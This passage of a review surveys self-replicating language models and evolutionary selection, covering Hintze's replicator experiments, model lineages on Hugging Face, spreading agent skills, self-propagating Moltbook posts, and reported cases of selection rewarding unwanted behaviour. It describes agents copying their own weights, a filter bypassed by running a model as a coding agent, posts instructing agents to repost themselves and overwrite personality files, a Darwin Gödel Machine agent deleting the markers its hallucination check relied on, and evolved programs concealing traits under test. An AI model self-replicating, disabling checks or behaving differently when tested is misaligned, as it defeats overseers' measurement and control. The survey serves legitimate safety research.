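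| It teaches a new model from its own output | A program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the program | Days on one GPU |
| It copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run |

Pan and colleagues had already demonstrated the plain file copy. Hintze tested the next three methods and only discussed the last.

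### A genome that trains its own offspring

A language model cannot normally read its own weights, but it can write text, and a computer can run that text as a program. In Hintze's first experiments, the genome is such a text, and it passes from parent to offspring in a cycle:

1. The environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome as a program.
2. The program creates a new network with random weights and trains it on the genome's own text until the network has nearly memorised it.
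3. The box prompts the trained network with the words "Let there be life!", and the network writes out a text one character at a time.
4. This text is the offspring's genome, and the box runs it in turn.

The genome serves both as instructions and as text to copy, as the tape does in von Neumann's scheme. Mutations come from the third step, in which the network gives every possible character a probability at each position in the text and the box picks one at random according to those probabilities. A network that gives the right character a probability of 99.98% will make a mistake about once in 5,000 characters.

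The first genome had 1,791 characters. If each character had a 99.98% chance of being copied correctly, about 70% of the offspring (0.9998¹⁷⁹¹) would be exact copies. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations of 20 offspring each, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. Better memorising reduces copying mistakes, and because the genome controls the training, copying accuracy can itself evolve.

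None of the inexact offspring in this lineage could reproduce. One saved its trained network under a misspelled name, so the box never found it. To test whether mutations can be inherited, Hintze added about 1,000 characters of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One offspring then had a misspelled word in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

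The replicators depend heavily on the box, which runs the programs and picks the characters. Hintze compares it to the cell that a virus infects. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the box, unlike the program in a genetic algorithm, treats every genome by the same rules and never inspects or edits one. But unlike a cell, the box exists only because Hintze built it for the experiment. It also cuts the replicators off from the network and from each other's files, partly for safety and partly so that no offspring can simply copy its parent's weights.

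### Which models can write a replicator

Claude Opus 5.5, working as Hintze's coding agent, wrote the first genome, so evolution did not produce it. The model also wrote the other genomes and code in the study. Hintze then asked 34 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 through a direct request, to write a genome from a description of the box. Each model had up to five attempts per conversation and received an error report after each failure. A genome counted as working if its offspring could also reproduce.

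| Group | Working replicator | No working replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Nine flagship models | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Laguna S 2.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nemotron 3.5 Super | Grok 4.7, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Claude Opus 5.5 (blocked by its provider's filter), Inkling (unavailable) |
| Seven open models with 14–32 billion weights | Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B | Five others |
| Eighteen models of up to 30 billion weights, compressed to run locally | None | All |

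Only the filter on Claude Opus 5.5 produced a refusal, and that filter did not stop the model from writing genomes when it ran as a coding agent. The failures are weaker evidence than the successes because most models were tested in only one conversation. For instance, Qwen3.8 27B failed where Qwen3.6 27B succeeded, but another conversation might have reversed that result.

### Selection for better copying

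The first genome was already too good at copying itself to show much improvement, so Hintze started a population with a deliberately poor one. Its learning rate was so low that the network had not fully memorised the text when training ended, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. The genome also had 48 lines of simple arithmetic that together set the network's size and how it trained. A damaged line dropped out of the calculation, which changed a setting slightly, so mutations could alter the replicator without breaking it.

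Each of the 100 members of the population could use up to 40 trillion calculations per generation. Training its own network used part of this, and producing each offspring used another trillion. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. It did not score them, so a replicator spread only by leaving more offspring that worked.

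The population nearly failed at the start. Few of the ancestor's offspring worked, so most of the 100 places went to broken genomes, and for three generations only 7 to 12 members could reproduce. Then two mutations spread, each of which ran two lines of arithmetic together and so disabled both:

| Generation | Main change | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ancestor | 24 | 2 |
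| 2 | A wider network | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | A higher learning rate | 25 | 21 |

The wider network took more computation to train, so its carrier had fewer offspring, but six times as many of them were exact copies. After 16 generations, 92% of copies were exact. If errors were spread evenly over the text, the error rate fell from about one in 950 characters to one in 33,000. All 88 working members of the last generation had inherited both mutations.

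Hintze could trace the improvement to particular inherited changes, which is good evidence that selection can act on such replicators. But the evidence comes from one population, so it does not show how often a poor replicator would improve before dying out.

In an earlier population, Hintze had selected for speed instead, and the surrounding program chose parents in proportion to how quickly they trained their networks. A mutant with ruined settings was extremely fast because it barely trained its network, but that network could not write a working genome. The mutant took 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17, and the population died out in generation 18. Under the budget rule, the same mutant could have filled the pool with broken offspring for one generation but could not have kept spreading, because it had no working descendants.

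### Adaptation and drift

Organisms do more than copy themselves, so Hintze next gave replicators other content to carry. Running populations for hundreds of generations would have required too many resources, so the program followed single lineages. At each step, it replaced the parent with the best offspring it had tested, even if that offspring was worse.

One genome carried an abridged short story in its comments. The genome's score was A²/C, where A is the share of offspring that work and C is the cost of a copy. A is squared because a lineage continues only if the offspring's offspring work too.

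The number of calculations needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. The network lost its attention layer, the part that relates each character to earlier ones. It could still reproduce a fixed text by storing which character belongs in which position. Selection for copying with fewer calculations had thus removed a central part of a modern language model. The story, which brought no reward, lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282.

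A second genome carried 100 facts, and its network could initially answer questions about all of them. Knowing these facts did not count towards the score. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the network answered 84 questions correctly. No beneficial mutations arose in this lineage.

The third genome carried a controller for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has a blind spot, so it cannot tell the two sizes apart at a glance and has to remember what it saw earlier. The controller is a table of 64 letters that determines how the agent moves and what it remembers. A random table solves about 47% of the 80 test cases, and the best possible table without memory solves 77.5%.

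If the network had memorised the table as well as it memorised the rest of the genome, almost every offspring would have had the same controller. The genome therefore trained its network on several versions of itself, with about one in 16 of the table's letters replaced at random. This made the network's predictions uncertain for the table but not for the code around it. Offspring differed from their parent in about four letters of the table, and on average 16 of 20 offspring matched the parent everywhere else.

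When selection used only the game score, the lineage beat the best memoryless controller within eight steps and had a perfect controller at step 107, after 75 minutes on one GPU. The same search was about as fast when an ordinary program mutated the table, so the language model gave no advantage. The experiment's contribution was to show that a self-replicating model can adapt to a task while it continues to reproduce. This was selective breeding, because people wrote the score and the surrounding program applied it.

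Parts of the replicator that the score did not measure got worse. At step 2, a mutation roughly doubled the resources needed to make a copy. At step 97, the code that varied the controller mutated and could no longer write three of the 12 letters it used. The lineage still reached a perfect score, but later improvements might have needed those letters.

### Weights as the genome

Training a new network for every offspring takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried using the weights as the genome. In this version, the network writes a program that copies the network's weights, changes some of them at random and saves the result. The offspring inherits these weights and writes its own version of the program. A mistake in the program affects only that one act of reproduction, because the program is not passed on.

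Each network had 10,761 weights, and its text also included a controller for the block-catching game. The surrounding program gave networks a 20% advantage for each extra test case their controllers handled. The ancestor handled 50% of the cases. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 networks at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

| Weights changed per copy, on average | Networks that still worked at the end | Mean accuracy at the end | Accuracy of the best population |
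|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75 of 100 populations died out | 57% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 0.03 | 75% | 57% | 68% |

No population came near a perfect controller. Most of the text was code for reproduction, so most mutations that changed the text damaged that code. At high mutation rates, harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them. Lower rates did less damage but produced fewer new controllers.

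At the highest mutation rate, 12 populations neither died out nor improved. Each had independently evolved networks that wrote a comment mark in the middle of the line of code that changes the weights, so the computer ignored the rest of the line. These networks still copied their weights but no longer mutated them. The change spread because mutation did not damage the offspring of networks that had it.

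Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero. All 80 populations under this rule died out, either from accumulated damage or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

These populations are the clearest evidence that selection can make a self-copying model stop evolving. The game-playing lineage avoided the problem because it varied only its controller. A better-designed replicator might protect its copying code in the same way, though Hintze leaves open whether it could do so with weights. The experiment used networks so small that a single changed weight could ruin the program. Its failure rates may not apply to large pretrained models, which tolerated small weight changes well and sometimes improved in Gan and Isola's random-noise experiments.

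### Teaching a real language model's child

The networks in these experiments had at most 1.2 million weights and stored almost nothing except their genomes. To test whether a real language model could reproduce, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest available, with 0.6 billion weights. It was too small to write a replicator, so Hintze fine-tuned it to output a memorized one.

Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text, far too many to fit in a genome, so the child has to learn from its parent. The genome's program first has the parent write a large body of text without any prompt. It then creates a child with random weights and trains it to match the parent's probabilities for every next token in that text. It also occasionally trains the child on the genome.

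The child learned the genome long before it learned most of what its parent knew. After 2 billion tokens, 13 of 16 genomes that it wrote worked, and 11 were exact copies. To measure knowledge, Hintze used seven benchmarks and calculated this ratio for each:

recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance)

On a test with four choices, for example, guessing gives 25%. If a parent scores 65% and its child 39%, recovery is (39 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 0.35. In the experiment, the child's average recovery was 0.36, about a third of its parent's margin over chance. It recovered 78% of the margin on science questions that came with a helpful paragraph, but only 12% on a test of common sense. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with its parent's 79.

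The child agreed with its parent most often on text like the parent's own output, and it best retained the facts in which the parent's confidence was highest. Rare knowledge seldom appears in what a model generates unprompted, so the child has little chance to learn it. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, as other researchers have found when they train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

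Producing one such child took about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre GPU, and cost $100 to $200, or took three days on a consumer graphics card. Using 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and Hintze projects that the child would then answer 57 of the 100 factual questions. Producing 100 such children on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. Hintze concludes that evolving a population of high-fidelity copies is infeasible for now.

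That conclusion depends on the budget. At the same rental price, 100 of these children would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000 per generation, and 100 rented GPUs could train them in about ten days. A company could afford that for a model this small, but not for a flagship-sized one. More money might not fix the loss of knowledge, because Hintze's best-fitting curve for recovery levels off at about 0.41. The evidence for this ceiling is weak, since a straight line fits the data equally well.

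The experiment also ended before showing a continuing lineage. Hintze used a genome written by a child trained on 800 million tokens to produce one grandchild, which trained on only 100 million tokens and could not write a working genome. Children with that little training had failed in the same way, so the short training is probably the cause, but nobody has yet seen a real language model reproduce by teaching for more than two generations.

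Hintze also considers model size an obstacle, since the smallest model that wrote a working replicator has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. This obstacle is smaller than it seems, because a model can recite a genome it didn't write, and a person or a larger model has to supply that genome only once. Hintze is more concerned about very small replicators, which need little enough computing power to evolve today and which someone could select for a harmful task.

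### Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy

A large model could reproduce by copying its weights and then fine-tuning the copy on texts that it had inherited from its own parent and altered. Copying would start the offspring with all of its parent's knowledge, some of which would be lost in teaching, and fine-tuning on the altered texts would add the variation that exact copying lacks. The offspring would pass on both its new weights and the texts.

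Each part of a system in which language models reproduce themselves already exists in some form. Agents can copy their own weights and start the copy. Hintze lists systems in which language models write their own fine-tuning data, and others in which programs merge, mutate and select whole models. Population-based training comes close, but people supply the training data and an outside program does the copying. Hintze knows of no system that inherits, mutates and selects the fine-tuning texts themselves, and did not test one.

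This method would probably work better than mutating weights at random. An odd or useless training text would probably do little harm to a large model, whereas a random change to one of Hintze's tiny networks often destroyed its ability to reproduce. With fewer broken offspring, selection would also put less pressure on the lineage to stop varying. One fine-tuning run also takes far less compute than teaching a new model from random weights.

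But the obstacles from the other experiments would remain. A lineage could still stop altering its texts and return to exact copying. Repeated fine-tuning can degrade older skills, and any ability that did not help a model reproduce could drift, as the facts did in Hintze's second lineage. The model would also need enough computing power to both train and run its offspring, and the self-copying tests did not require agents to do any training.

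Hintze calls this method "Lamarckian self-modification" and doubts that it would count as Darwinian evolution, because offspring would inherit traits their parents had acquired. Lewontin's broader conditions allow for acquired traits, so a population of such models would meet them if some models left more offspring because of what they had inherited. But if the models chose texts to make their offspring better, much of any improvement would come from what they chose to pass on rather than from selection.

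## Observations of AI models and agents in circulation

Developers copy and fine-tune the weights of language models every day, and many publish the results for others to copy. The largest public collection is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download a model. Agents also pick up short texts, such as instructions and personality descriptions, and a few include a request to pass them on. All of this happens outside experiments, so researchers can only look for heredity and selection in the traces that copying leaves.

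### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models. An uploader can tag a model with its parent and say whether it is a fine-tuned version, a merge, a quantization (the same weights stored less precisely to save memory) or an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of an unchanged model). The researchers joined these tags into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, headed a tree of 147 models over five generations. Only two of its 18 children, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

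The researchers measured how alike two related models are by comparing their metadata rather than their weights. A model's metadata lists its licence, languages, task and other labels, and the researchers treated it as the model's DNA. They counted the terms in each model's metadata, gave rare terms more importance, and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two models have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. For example, two models that each have three equally weighted labels and share two of them score 2/3. Five other measures, some based on the models' documentation, showed the same general trends.

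Related models resembled each other much more than random pairs did, but siblings fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If every child changes a random tenth of its traits, it shares 90% of them with its parent but only about 81% with a sibling, because both siblings have changed. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same way.

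In 320,065 parent-child pairs, 15% of the children had a different licence from their parent. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive or share-alike ones, even though Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement. One ranking of licences matches the direction of 84% of the changes. If changes were equally common in both directions, no ranking could match much more than half. Children also listed fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long.

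Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to the market and to developers' habits, but training software may also explain part of them. About 30% of derived models have documentation labeled as automatically generated, and this label appears only in fine-tuned models and adapters, so the training software probably writes it. If the same software also fills in some of the metadata, two models derived with the same tool will have similar metadata regardless of how similar their weights are.

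In the Price equation, a difference between parent and child belongs to the transmission term. The drift towards permissive licences is therefore not evidence of selection, which would require permissively licensed models to have more offspring. Unlike in genetics, the transmission term is large here and has a consistent direction, because developers decide what to change. A licence is also not part of the weights, so copying the file does not pass it on, and a person or tool has to record it again.

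The number of offspring varies enormously. The fine-tuning data contain 191,072 parent-child links and 119.8 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings. But a model may have thousands of children because its maker is famous or because it was released early. The researchers did not test Lewontin's third condition, that the children of prolific models tend to be prolific themselves. They measured copying and unequal reproduction directly but measured heredity only in labels, so selection on inherited traits remains an inference.

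### Checking descent from the weights

Many uploaders do not name the model theirs was derived from. According to *modelDNA* (2026), Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026, and an earlier survey found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. The family trees therefore cover a minority of models, and developers who document their work may not be typical.

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes a partial remedy. To build a network of models uploaded up to February 2026, the researchers searched several metadata fields for each model's parent instead of relying on one. A model's weights can also be used to check its ancestry independently of the metadata. *modelDNA* lists at least ten papers that found traces of descent after fine-tuning, merging or pruning. The method it introduces can also estimate how much each parent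 contributed to a merged model.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a method to recover whole lineage trees, assuming that no intermediate model is missing. That is a strong assumption for public models, since a developer may fine-tune a model three times and upload only the last version.

Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of relatives because merges have more than one parent. They suggest that as merging becomes more popular, nearly all models on the site may join a single family. Ordinary merging is unlikely to do this by itself because it needs parents with the same base model, so it normally joins two branches of one tree, much as animals breed within their species.

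### Skills that spread between agents

Rana and Singh list prompts, memories, adapters, tools and code among the things agents could inherit. The best records are of skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to match the skill's description. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026, public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub contained 3.8 million skill files, of which 50.5% were exact copies of another file. Skills have no central registry, so developers reuse them by copying folders. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) describes a marketplace with over two million listings, four times as many as six months earlier, where modified copies carry no record of their source.

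Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the edit histories of skill files to date the 2.2 million times a project acquired a skill, because a count of identical files doesn't show who copied from whom. If a project added ten or more skill files at once, and a single earlier project already had at least half of the skills that were not new, Seddik treated the earlier project as the source. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 projects over 12 generations of copies.

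Installation software had recorded the true source and date for 1,534 folders, so Seddik could check the method against those records. The reconstructed copying date was within a week of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, but the method identified the recorded source in only 26.7%, because it usually attributed the skills to a large catalogue that also held them.

Only 20.9% of copied skills followed a later edit of their source, whereas copied code files adopt security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. Seddik cites a finding that developers never modify 53% of the skills they reuse from registries.

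Modified copies of skills gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. Owners' own edits added and removed this ability about equally often, and the net gain came from owners replacing their copy with another existing version. Their choice of version favored that ability overall, which is the closest thing to selection in the skill data. But this is weak evidence that owners preferred more powerful skills, since they may have just taken whichever version was newest.

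Almost all copies came from a few projects, and most copies were not copied again. Developers mostly copied whole catalogues of skills, so a mediocre skill could spread because of the others in its catalogue. Some copies could not fully work in their new location, because skills in the folders of other agents often named tools that only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides.

The data do not show how many of these copies were made by people rather than agents. A coding agent can add a skill to a project as easily as a developer can, and Destefanis and colleagues say it is an open question how many skills agents create or maintain. There is less evidence about other things that agents might inherit. Adapters appear in the Hugging Face trees but rarely have descendants, and Laufer and colleagues left them out of the comparison of relatives. Agents' memories are mostly private files.

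### Moltbook and posts that ask for reposting

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents typically ran on OpenClaw, a program that activates an agent every few hours and gives it a personality file it can edit. Within days, agents were posting about their own consciousness and had a religion called Crustafarianism. Some observers took this for a culture emerging among machines.

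People had a large part in the activity on Moltbook. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts running the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that anyone could post as any agent through the unsecured database. Li tried to separate autonomous from human-prompted activity by timing, because an agent that wakes on a schedule posts at regular intervals, while a person prompts one at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals between posts by their mean, which gives a number near zero for an agent that posts every four hours. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced. None of six themes that attracted wide attention, including Crustafarianism, started with a clearly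 autonomous agent.

The percentages are less reliable than they look, because neither the content of the posts nor the profiles of the agents' owners matched the timing classes. Li's main check is a 44-hour shutdown, but Li writes in one passage that the agents prompted by people returned first and in another that the scheduled agents did. The ownership records and the open database are better evidence of human involvement.

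Text that spreads from agent to agent would leave a different trace, because other agents would keep posting it after its author stopped. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for this trace in Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they searched the remaining 700,000 or so posts for phrases such as "repost this". A language model then reviewed the 35,000 matches and judged about 2,000 of them, from some 400 accounts, to be real attempts at self-spreading text. The researchers then searched the rest of the site for posts that resembled these.

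The most prominent attempt was an invitation for agents to post in a certain section of the forum, save this rule in their memory and append the whole invitation to their future posts. Some agents did so, but seven accounts with closely synchronised timing, probably run by one person, wrote most of the posts. When those accounts stopped, the others soon stopped too. The text had been copied once but did not spread further. For text to keep spreading, each agent that adopts it must pass it on to at least one other on average. If one reader in five adopts it, each adopter has to reach more than five new readers.

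The religion Crustafarianism lasted a little longer after its main promoter slowed down. Its posts included an installation command that overwrote an agent's personality file, but agents other than the promoter wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing the command. Human owners who had heard of the religion may account for some of the other posts about it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured attempts at copying and found no sustained spread, so there was little opportunity for selection between variants. Their keyword search would have missed text that spread without explicit instructions to copy it, but in laboratory experiments, texts without clear instructions to pass them on soon stopped spreading. Texts with such instructions passed along chains of agents and sometimes changed along the way, though a short warning in the agents' own instructions protected them almost completely.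 *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) adds little here because it counted persuasive posts without tracking their spread over time.

### Personas that people carry between models

Chatbot personas that users copy from one chatbot to another attracted attention in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) draws on hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had awakened a hidden character in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Lopez named the characters "spiral personas" because they had similar interests, especially spirals and machine consciousness. Their users posted "seeds", prompts meant to produce such a persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it. Some users moved a persona to another company's model, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

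Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, GPT-5, and about half produced a similar persona. This is modest evidence of heredity, since a short text can recreate some of the character in a model with different weights, but similar personas could also arise independently because the models were trained on similar text. The evidence for selection is weaker because Lopez gathered the cases by hand and had no count of how often each seed was copied or how many seeds failed.

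People did the copying here as well. *Parasitic AI*, an account of the same phenomenon by the non-profit CivAI, quotes a user who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". It estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as spreading seeds. Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, observes that the comparison to parasites has so far mostly been used to describe the phenomenon, and asks what it would predict.

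Personas can also pass from one model to another through training data. Sydney was the persona of an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and people wrote a great deal about it online in 2023. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), researchers collected 378 texts from each of 12 models, most of which were trained after that online discussion began. They sometimes evoked the persona by telling a model "You are Sydney". The resulting persona may not match the original closely, because the models learned it partly from what people wrote about it. Some spiral-persona users publish manifestos in the hope of reaching future models the same way, but it is unknown whether any have had an effect.

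### Computer viruses and worms

Computer viruses and worms have been copying themselves onto other people's computers since the 1980s. A virus attaches itself to a file or program and runs when someone opens it, while a worm spreads over a network by itself. Unlike a model on Hugging Face, a worm contains the instructions for copying itself, and nobody has to approve each copy. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, was still infecting unpatched computers more than ten years later.

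Differential spread among computer viruses is easy to observe, since some strains reach millions of machines and others almost none. Viruses also have inherited variation, but people have designed most of it. When antivirus companies learn to recognise a strain, its author or a rival usually writes a new version. Polymorphic viruses change with every copy because a programmer gave them a routine that disguises their code. This routine normally changes how the virus looks to a scanner, but not what it does.

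Accidental mutations have mattered much less in malware than deliberate changes, because most of them break the program. There were exceptions in the 1990s, when Microsoft Word sometimes corrupted viruses written in its macro language as it copied them, and some of the damaged versions could still spread. But malware has depended on programmers for nearly all its new abilities, even though it has reproduced for decades without anyone controlling it.

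Language models could weaken that dependence, because they can rewrite code or text and often leave it working. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that the two kinds of spread can combine. On a simulated version of Moltbook, their persuasive posts failed to spread alone. The posts had moderate success with one model after the researchers added an installation script that overwrote the agent's personality file, much as an ordinary virus would.

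### Why popularity is not reproduction

In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a program that detects explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Every download creates an exact copy, but the copy adds a branch to the family tree only if somebody modifies it and publishes the result. A model can therefore be downloaded often and leave few descendants. Download counts also don't show how many copies are running, and companies that keep their weights private do not appear in the trees.

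The traces also differ in what made the copies:

| What spreads | What usually starts a copy | Inherited variation | Differences in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face | Developers | Measured in labels, not in weights | Measured, causes unknown |
| Agent skills | Developers, perhaps some agents | Measured in the text | Measured, mostly through catalogues |
| Self-spreading posts on Moltbook | Accounts that people run, a few agents | Not measured | Measured, no lasting spread |
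| Spiral personas | Users, sometimes at a chatbot's suggestion | Inferred from collected cases | Inferred |
| Viruses and worms | The programs | Documented, mostly written by people | Documented |

The last row is the only one where the thing that spreads regularly starts its own copying. A fine-tuned Llama model exists because a developer ran a training script, and if developers stopped, the Llama family would stop growing. Models have copied themselves in deliberate tests, but none of the public family trees records a model that did so unprompted. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because if an agent uploaded a modified copy of its own weights through its owner's account, the copy would look like any other fine-tuned model.

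When many developers independently choose what to copy, they may produce results that none of them intended. Researchers dispute whether that amounts to an ecosystem, and better records would help settle the factual part of the dispute. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges. Those records would also have to include who or what started each copy, because otherwise researchers could not distinguish a popular model from one that reproduces itself.

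## Reported cases of selection rewarding the wrong behaviour

Selection favours any trait that gets a candidate selected, even one the designers didn't want. Reported failures have three main causes: a score can miss something people care about, candidates can evolve to recognise a pattern in the test, or a trait that nobody selects can change while selection acts on others. The first two have caused failures even in experiments where people controlled all the copying and nothing reproduced itself.

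Many of the best-known cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, for which Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 and published 32. Such a collection can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because people submitted their most surprising stories and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned.

### Scores that miss what people want

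In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over. He solved this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

A corrected score can still reward the wrong behaviour. In a later experiment, Krcah wanted creatures that jumped and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and creatures evolved with a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air, and some scored nearly ten times better without jumping.

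GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, scores evolved programs by the number of tests they pass. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

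An outside program did the copying in all these experiments, and the researchers could change the score or stop the run at any time. They had full control over reproduction, but they used the score to select what was copied, so wherever the score didn't match what they wanted, selection could favour behaviour they hadn't intended.

The same problem occurs when language models propose the mutations, and the exploits can be more elaborate. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes over 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments that eleven mathematicians ran in three months, and calls reward hacking "a frequent failure pattern" in such work. In one case, the evolved program defined a new kind of list in which length had a different meaning. An AI reviewer caught many known loopholes before a run began, but others appeared during runs. The study doesn't report what share of experiments had this problem, so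 "frequent" is an informed impression. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports unintentional reward hacking when AlphaEvolve was used in safety research.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two failures. The evolving programs selected which entries to keep in a language model's working memory, up to a fixed limit. In the first failure, the evaluator did not check that programs stayed within this limit, and one that exceeded it got a high score. In the second, a candidate program changed code that was supposed to be locked. The software did not enforce the lock, and the default prompt for the language model writing the programs did not mention it.

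Evolution makes such failures worse by spreading them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one program with a falsely high score can be chosen as a parent so often that its descendants fill the population. Its system, Vesper, has a separate agent inspect each candidate's code and bars programs suspected of cheating from becoming parents. This should help, but any cheating program that the agent misses can still become a parent.

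### A Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled a check

The language model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes produced made-up results for tools it had not run, such as software tests. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether it could evolve agents that avoided this. They scored each agent on three programming tasks, with a maximum score of 2.

One agent scored 1.67 by removing some of the invented results. Another reached a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications to the starting agent, by removing the markers that the check relied on despite an instruction to leave them alone. This agent could still invent results, but the check no longer detected them.

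Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the researchers caught this problem quickly because the archive had recorded every change in each agent's line of descent. Someone still has to read such a record, which is much easier with 150 agents than with millions. The researchers had also hidden the checking code from the agents. They found that gaming was more common when agents could see the code, but hiding it did not prevent this case.

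This is good evidence that an agent editing its own code can interfere with the measurement of its success. It does not show how often that would happen on ordinary benchmarks, where Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

### Organisms that stopped reproducing under test

Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the EQU experiments in Avida, wanted to study how Avida's self-copying programs adapt to high mutation rates. A population can evolve to tolerate harmful mutations better, but it can also evolve to copy itself faster, and Ofria wanted to study only the first effect. The system therefore paused at every mutation and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted mutants that were faster than their parents and kept the others in the population.

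Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. The test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, and some had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They appeared not to reproduce during the test, so the system kept them, and in the main environment they copied themselves faster than their parents.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Organisms now performed the tasks that earned them extra speed only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow enough to survive. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so an organism had to pass only once, and its exact copies were not tested.

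The remedy that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and delete any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because this check measured reproduction over time, organisms could not avoid it without giving up their faster replication.

Although this is a single anecdote, it is strong evidence about the cause because Ofria found the cue, removed it and saw the population adapt to the new test. It also shows that concealment can evolve without intention or intelligence, since any mutation that lowered an organism's speed under test but not elsewhere would have spread. The Z80 programs that stopped early only during tests are an independent example of organisms that evolved to distinguish tests from other conditions.

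Avida organisms copy themselves, but candidates copied by an outside program can also adapt to a pattern in a test. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The program always alternated food and poison, so a network could be right every time by eating one object and refusing the next. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

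These networks exploited a pattern in the test, but concealment would have given them no advantage because their score alone decided whether they reproduced. Concealment is an advantage when a trait is penalised in a test but rewarded elsewhere, as fast copying was in Ofria's experiment. People could create the same conditions without any self-reproduction, for example if a company discarded agents that failed a safety test and made more copies of those that earned the most in use. If breaking the rules is profitable, an agent that obeys them only during tests will be copied the most. Harris's deception result similarly assumes that people control which programs get resources.

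### Changes in traits that nobody selects

Mutations can degrade a trait that is not under selection, as happened to the stored facts in one of Hintze's replicating language models. Such drift has no set direction, but random changes to something that works usually make it worse. In self-improving agents, an unselected trait can also change because it is linked to a selected one.

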